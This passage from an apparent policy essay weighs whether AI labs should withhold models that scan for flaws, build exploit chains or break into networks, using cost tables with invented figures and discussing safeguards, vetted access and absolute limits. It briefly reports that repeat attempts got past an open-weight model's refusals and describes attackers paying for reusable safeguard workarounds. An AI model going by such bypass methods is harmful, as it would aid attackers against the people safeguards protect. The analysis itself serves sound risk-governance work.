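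Deciding whether to withhold scanning is harder, because an attacker who learns of a flaw can do great damage. But defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, and an attacker who runs a scan must still check the reports and build an exploit. The best use of a short delay is to let the maintainers of important software scan it first.

An exploit chain lets attackers skip the stage that was, on average, the most expensive in Google DeepMind's survey of famous attacks. Defenders can benefit from exploits too. PHP's developers left a known flaw open for two years partly because nobody had shown how to attack it. But defenders can usually fix a flaw without a complete exploit, so withholding the ability to build exploit chains hurts them less than withholding scanning. The damage from a release could also spread beyond browsers, since phone operating systems and router firmware have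 patch gaps too (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

A model's ability to break into networks unaided matters most when attackers are limited by labour. In *Tipping the Scales*, written for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) argues that sophisticated operations take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which may help explain why cyberattacks played a fairly small part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A model that did this work could let a state attack hundreds of targets on the day it chose, and would cut a criminal's cost per victim. Companies want to use this ability to test their own networks, but a vetted security firm can do that for them.

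The decisions in the last row apply to a model that is clearly better than the models people can download. A lab whose model is only as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploit chains would have little reason to restrict it.

### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose a lab has a model that builds exploit chains better than any free one. If the lab released it, attackers would do an extra $200 million of damage a month. Withholding it would prevent only 70 percent of that, or $140 million a month, because some attackers would find another way. Withholding would also cost defenders $50 million a month and other users $60 million a month, and the lab would have to spend $100 million once on secure storage, staff and checks. The second column assumes that the lab gives vetted defenders access, which cuts their loss to $10 million a month.

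| | Withheld from everyone | Vetted defenders have access |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented per month | $140m | $140m |
| Loss to defenders per month | $50m | $10m |
| Loss to other users per month | $60m | $60m |
| Net gain per month | $30m | $70m |
| Set-up cost | $100m | $100m |
| Result after three months | −$10m | $110m |
| Result after six months | $80m | $320m |

Withholding the model from everyone pays for itself after 3.3 months, so the decision depends on how soon a free equivalent appears. A lab that used Raschka's general figure of about three months would expect withholding to lose money, while one that used Epoch AI's figure of six months for exploit writing would expect to gain $80 million. With vetted access, the lab recovers its set-up cost in about six weeks, so the choice between the two figures hardly affects the decision.

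Other inputs can also reverse the result. The next table shows how much each could change, with the rest held constant, before six months of withholding stopped being worthwhile.

| Input | Assumed | Withheld from everyone | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm prevented | 70% | 63% | 43% |
| Extra harm per month after a release | $200m | $181m | $124m |
| Loss to other users per month | $60m | $73m | $113m |

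A 10 percent error in the harm estimate would reverse the decision in the middle column, and nobody can estimate the harm that precisely. Vetted access leaves much more room for error if the capability doesn't leak. Vetted access saves defenders $40 million a month, or 20 percent of the harm. If leaks through vetted users cut the share of harm prevented from 70 percent to below 50 percent, the lab would do better to give nobody access.

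Withholding the model for too long is the most expensive mistake in the example. Suppose a free equivalent appears after three months and attackers switch to it, but the lab withholds its model from everyone for another three months. The extra delay prevents no harm and costs $110 million a month, so the net loss grows from $10 million to $340 million. A restriction should therefore have an end date from the start, and the lab should have to justify any extension.

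### Safeguards as costs imposed on attackers

Most restrictions are partial, and they fit into the same calculation because each adds to the resources an attacker needs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to time. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In this one, testers try to get forbidden answers out of a model, and the developer records how long they take. The developer then adds that time to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected model, and estimates how much risk remains.

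If a model would save someone 40 hours by answering ten questions, and bypassing the safeguards takes three hours per answer, the model still saves 10 hours. At four hours per answer, it saves nothing. An attacker would probably stop asking the well-protected questions and use the model only for the rest, so it would still save some time. The safety case doesn't account for this, because it assumes that novices would ask the same questions in the same order with or without safeguards.

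The effect of an added cost depends heavily on whether the attacker pays it once or repeatedly. The group in the break-even example needs 1,000 targets to earn back a $40,000 exploit. If it can buy a reusable way around the safeguards for $15,000, it needs 1,375 targets. If the lab instead keeps closing the group's accounts, which adds $15 per target, the group needs 1,600. A lab should prefer safeguards that attackers have to defeat again each time, and should fix known workarounds quickly so that attackers can't pay for one once and keep using it.

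Identity checks make an attacker pay for a false or stolen identity and run a greater risk of arrest. They deter an amateur with a job and a family much more than a gang that no local police force will pursue. Honest users also lose some privacy and time to the checks.

A high price is a poor safeguard because it stops low-margin fraud but is unlikely to deter a gang that expects a $60,000 ransom. Withers points out that expensive models may favour attackers, who can pick a few targets while defenders have to cover everything. If a thorough scan costs $500 per program, a company pays $1 million to scan all 2,000 of its programs, while an attacker pays $10,000 to scan the 20 most promising. A lab that charges high prices should give defenders a discount or free credits, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

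Delay costs an attacker the profits they would have made in the meantime, and it may permanently lower later profits if defenders use the time to protect themselves. Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders are protected before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If attackers take five months on average to find a substitute and the lab waits four months to release the model, the chance is 67 percent for defenders who need two months on average, but only 35 percent for those who need six. Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the cases they simulated. That advice therefore doesn't depend on exact inputs, but the length of the head start does.

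All of these costs are capped at the extra expense of using the next-best tool, so a lab can usefully raise its safeguards only as far as its model is ahead. In the earlier example of an attack that cost $2,500 with a closed model and $4,000 with a free one, the cap is $1,500. Tightening safeguards beyond that point would protect nobody but would still block honest requests.

Developers can use fewer of these measures once they publish a model's weights. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Commey argues that removable safeguards may still be worth having because they deter casual users, as long as the misuse they prevent outweighs the legitimate security work they obstruct.

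A lab can also weaken the ability itself. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, said it had reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Yet AISI found that the model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, the first open-weight model to do so. It might have done better without the curbs, but even with them it gave attackers a very capable tool. A lab that weakens a model should test what it can still do, and use the results to decide whether to withhold it.

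Commey suggests an emergency mode for defenders whom the safeguards block. The provider would give identified responders wider access for a single case, in an isolated workspace with full logs. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready on the company's own computers before an incident, and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

### Who makes the estimates

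The calculation is less exact than it looks. Commey ranked four release policies, from controlled access to weights with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of them when the assumptions stayed within narrow ranges and in 32.3 percent when the ranges were wide, a difference that came only from the choice of ranges. Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities that a release decision depends on, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute and how much harm comes from people who attack only because a model is public.

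Only the lab knows some of the missing figures, such as what a delay costs it. A lab that wants to release can report a high cost, while one that sells vetted access has an incentive to report a low one. Commey notes that open release can be just as self-serving, since it may win a company customers and hurt its competitors while strangers suffer the harm from misuse.

Outside testers can check some of these estimates, such as the price of an exploit or how well a free model does the same job. For the rest, a lab could publish its ranges before the decision and compare them with what happened six months later. When the answer changes sign within the plausible range, as it does for the model withheld from everyone in the example, I would not rely on the central estimate. I would consider which mistake the lab can undo, since it can open access next month but can't recall weights it has released.

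Criminals can learn from a detailed published estimate which attack has just become profitable, which stage a model handles best and roughly what they should expect to pay. Established gangs could work this out by trying, but newcomers might not. The lab could publish its method, the overall range and the decision, and show the stage-by-stage figures only to government testers and a few outside experts. The public would then have to trust those reviewers, so they should at least not be the lab's customers or investors.

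### What an average hides

An expected loss of $200 million a month could mean thousands of frauds and extortions that add up to about that sum. It could also mean a 2 percent chance each month of a worm that does $10 billion in damage, and no losses otherwise. The calculation treats these as identical, although insurers, backups and the police can cope with the first much better than with the second.

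A lab would also learn much less from experience with the worm, since there is an 89 percent chance that nothing happens in the first half-year.

A small chance of disaster can determine whether a lab should withhold a capability. In the example, withholding for three months lost $10 million. If it also avoided a 0.2 percent chance of a $10 billion worm that was not counted in the $200 million, it would prevent another $20 million in expected harm and come out $10 million ahead. At a 0.05 percent chance, the added benefit would be only $5 million and release would be the better choice, but a lab has no test that can distinguish between the two probabilities.

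### The case for absolute limits

For the most extreme harms, a lab could set a limit in advance that doesn't depend on costs. Suppose a model might help someone start an epidemic that kills 10 million people. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the toll is 10,000. The lab can't tell from the available evidence which probability is right, and better data would come only from an actual epidemic. Revenue and convenience can make up for a quarter of heavy extortion losses, but not for an epidemic of this size.

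A written limit also gives employees and outsiders something definite to cite when a lab that is losing customers wants to loosen its rules.

The main argument against limits is that one lab's restraint may protect nobody. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation. In June, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a joint warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. If a hostile state already has an equivalent, Commey's model implies that withholding leaves the state as strong as before and takes a tool from defenders. In biology, the people who lose out would include vaccine developers.

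This argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. Someone who downloads a model that writes exploits equally well can use it that evening, but a novice with a model that answers biology questions without refusing may still be unable to do the laboratory work. A better model might help the novice succeed, so an AI developer shouldn't assume that a freely available model is equivalent just because it answers the questions.

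Limits can also be too broad. Almost any model that is useful in biology has a tiny chance of contributing to a disaster, so a rule against every such chance would forbid nearly all of them. A workable limit has to name an ability that testers can check for, and some dangerous abilities will fall outside it.

### A mixed rule

A mixed rule would set absolute limits for a short list of abilities and use the five questions for everything else. The list might include substantial help with a weapon that could cause an epidemic, and perhaps the ability to build a worm that spreads through widely used software without victims doing anything. A lab whose model crossed one of these limits would not publish the weights or offer the ability to the public, whatever its competitors had done. It could still let a few vetted researchers use the ability on the lab's own computers.

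Below the limits, the lab would estimate costs and benefits as a range, choose the mildest restriction that is sufficient, and set an end date. Commey lists events that should trigger an earlier review: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, or a failure by defenders to deliver the fixes they promised. Of the four abilities, the lab would release phishing text and scanning, and keep exploit chains and unaided intrusion behind vetting for as long as its model was well ahead of the free ones. The limit would apply to a model that could build worms.

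The hardest question is what to do when someone else publishes a model that crosses a limit. Keeping the limit may mean withholding a tool that every attacker already has, but letting it lapse automatically allows the least careful lab to set the standard for all the others. A compromise is to let the limit lapse only after outside testers have shown that the published model gives the same kinds of attacker the same help as the lab's own model would. Even then, the lab would offer only hosted access with safeguards and would not release the weights. OpenAI's clause on rivals is similar, except that OpenAI makes the judgment itself.

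This exception brings marginal risk back into a rule that was supposed to exclude it, but with the burden of proof reversed. The lab has to keep withholding the model until someone shows that it adds almost nothing, whereas the ordinary cost rule allows release unless someone can show that the model adds much.

Labs would also have an incentive to find that their models fall just short of a limit, since the consequences change sharply there. A lab could reduce this temptation by tightening access in steps as a model approaches the limit, and by letting outsiders run the tests. The worm limit would cause the most disputes, because building a self-spreading exploit takes similar skill to showing that a flaw is urgent. The damage from worms is also mostly financial, and countries recovered from WannaCry and NotPetya. A lab might reasonably leave worms to the cost rule and give more weight to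 rare, extreme outcomes when applying it. The case for a fixed limit is much stronger for epidemics.
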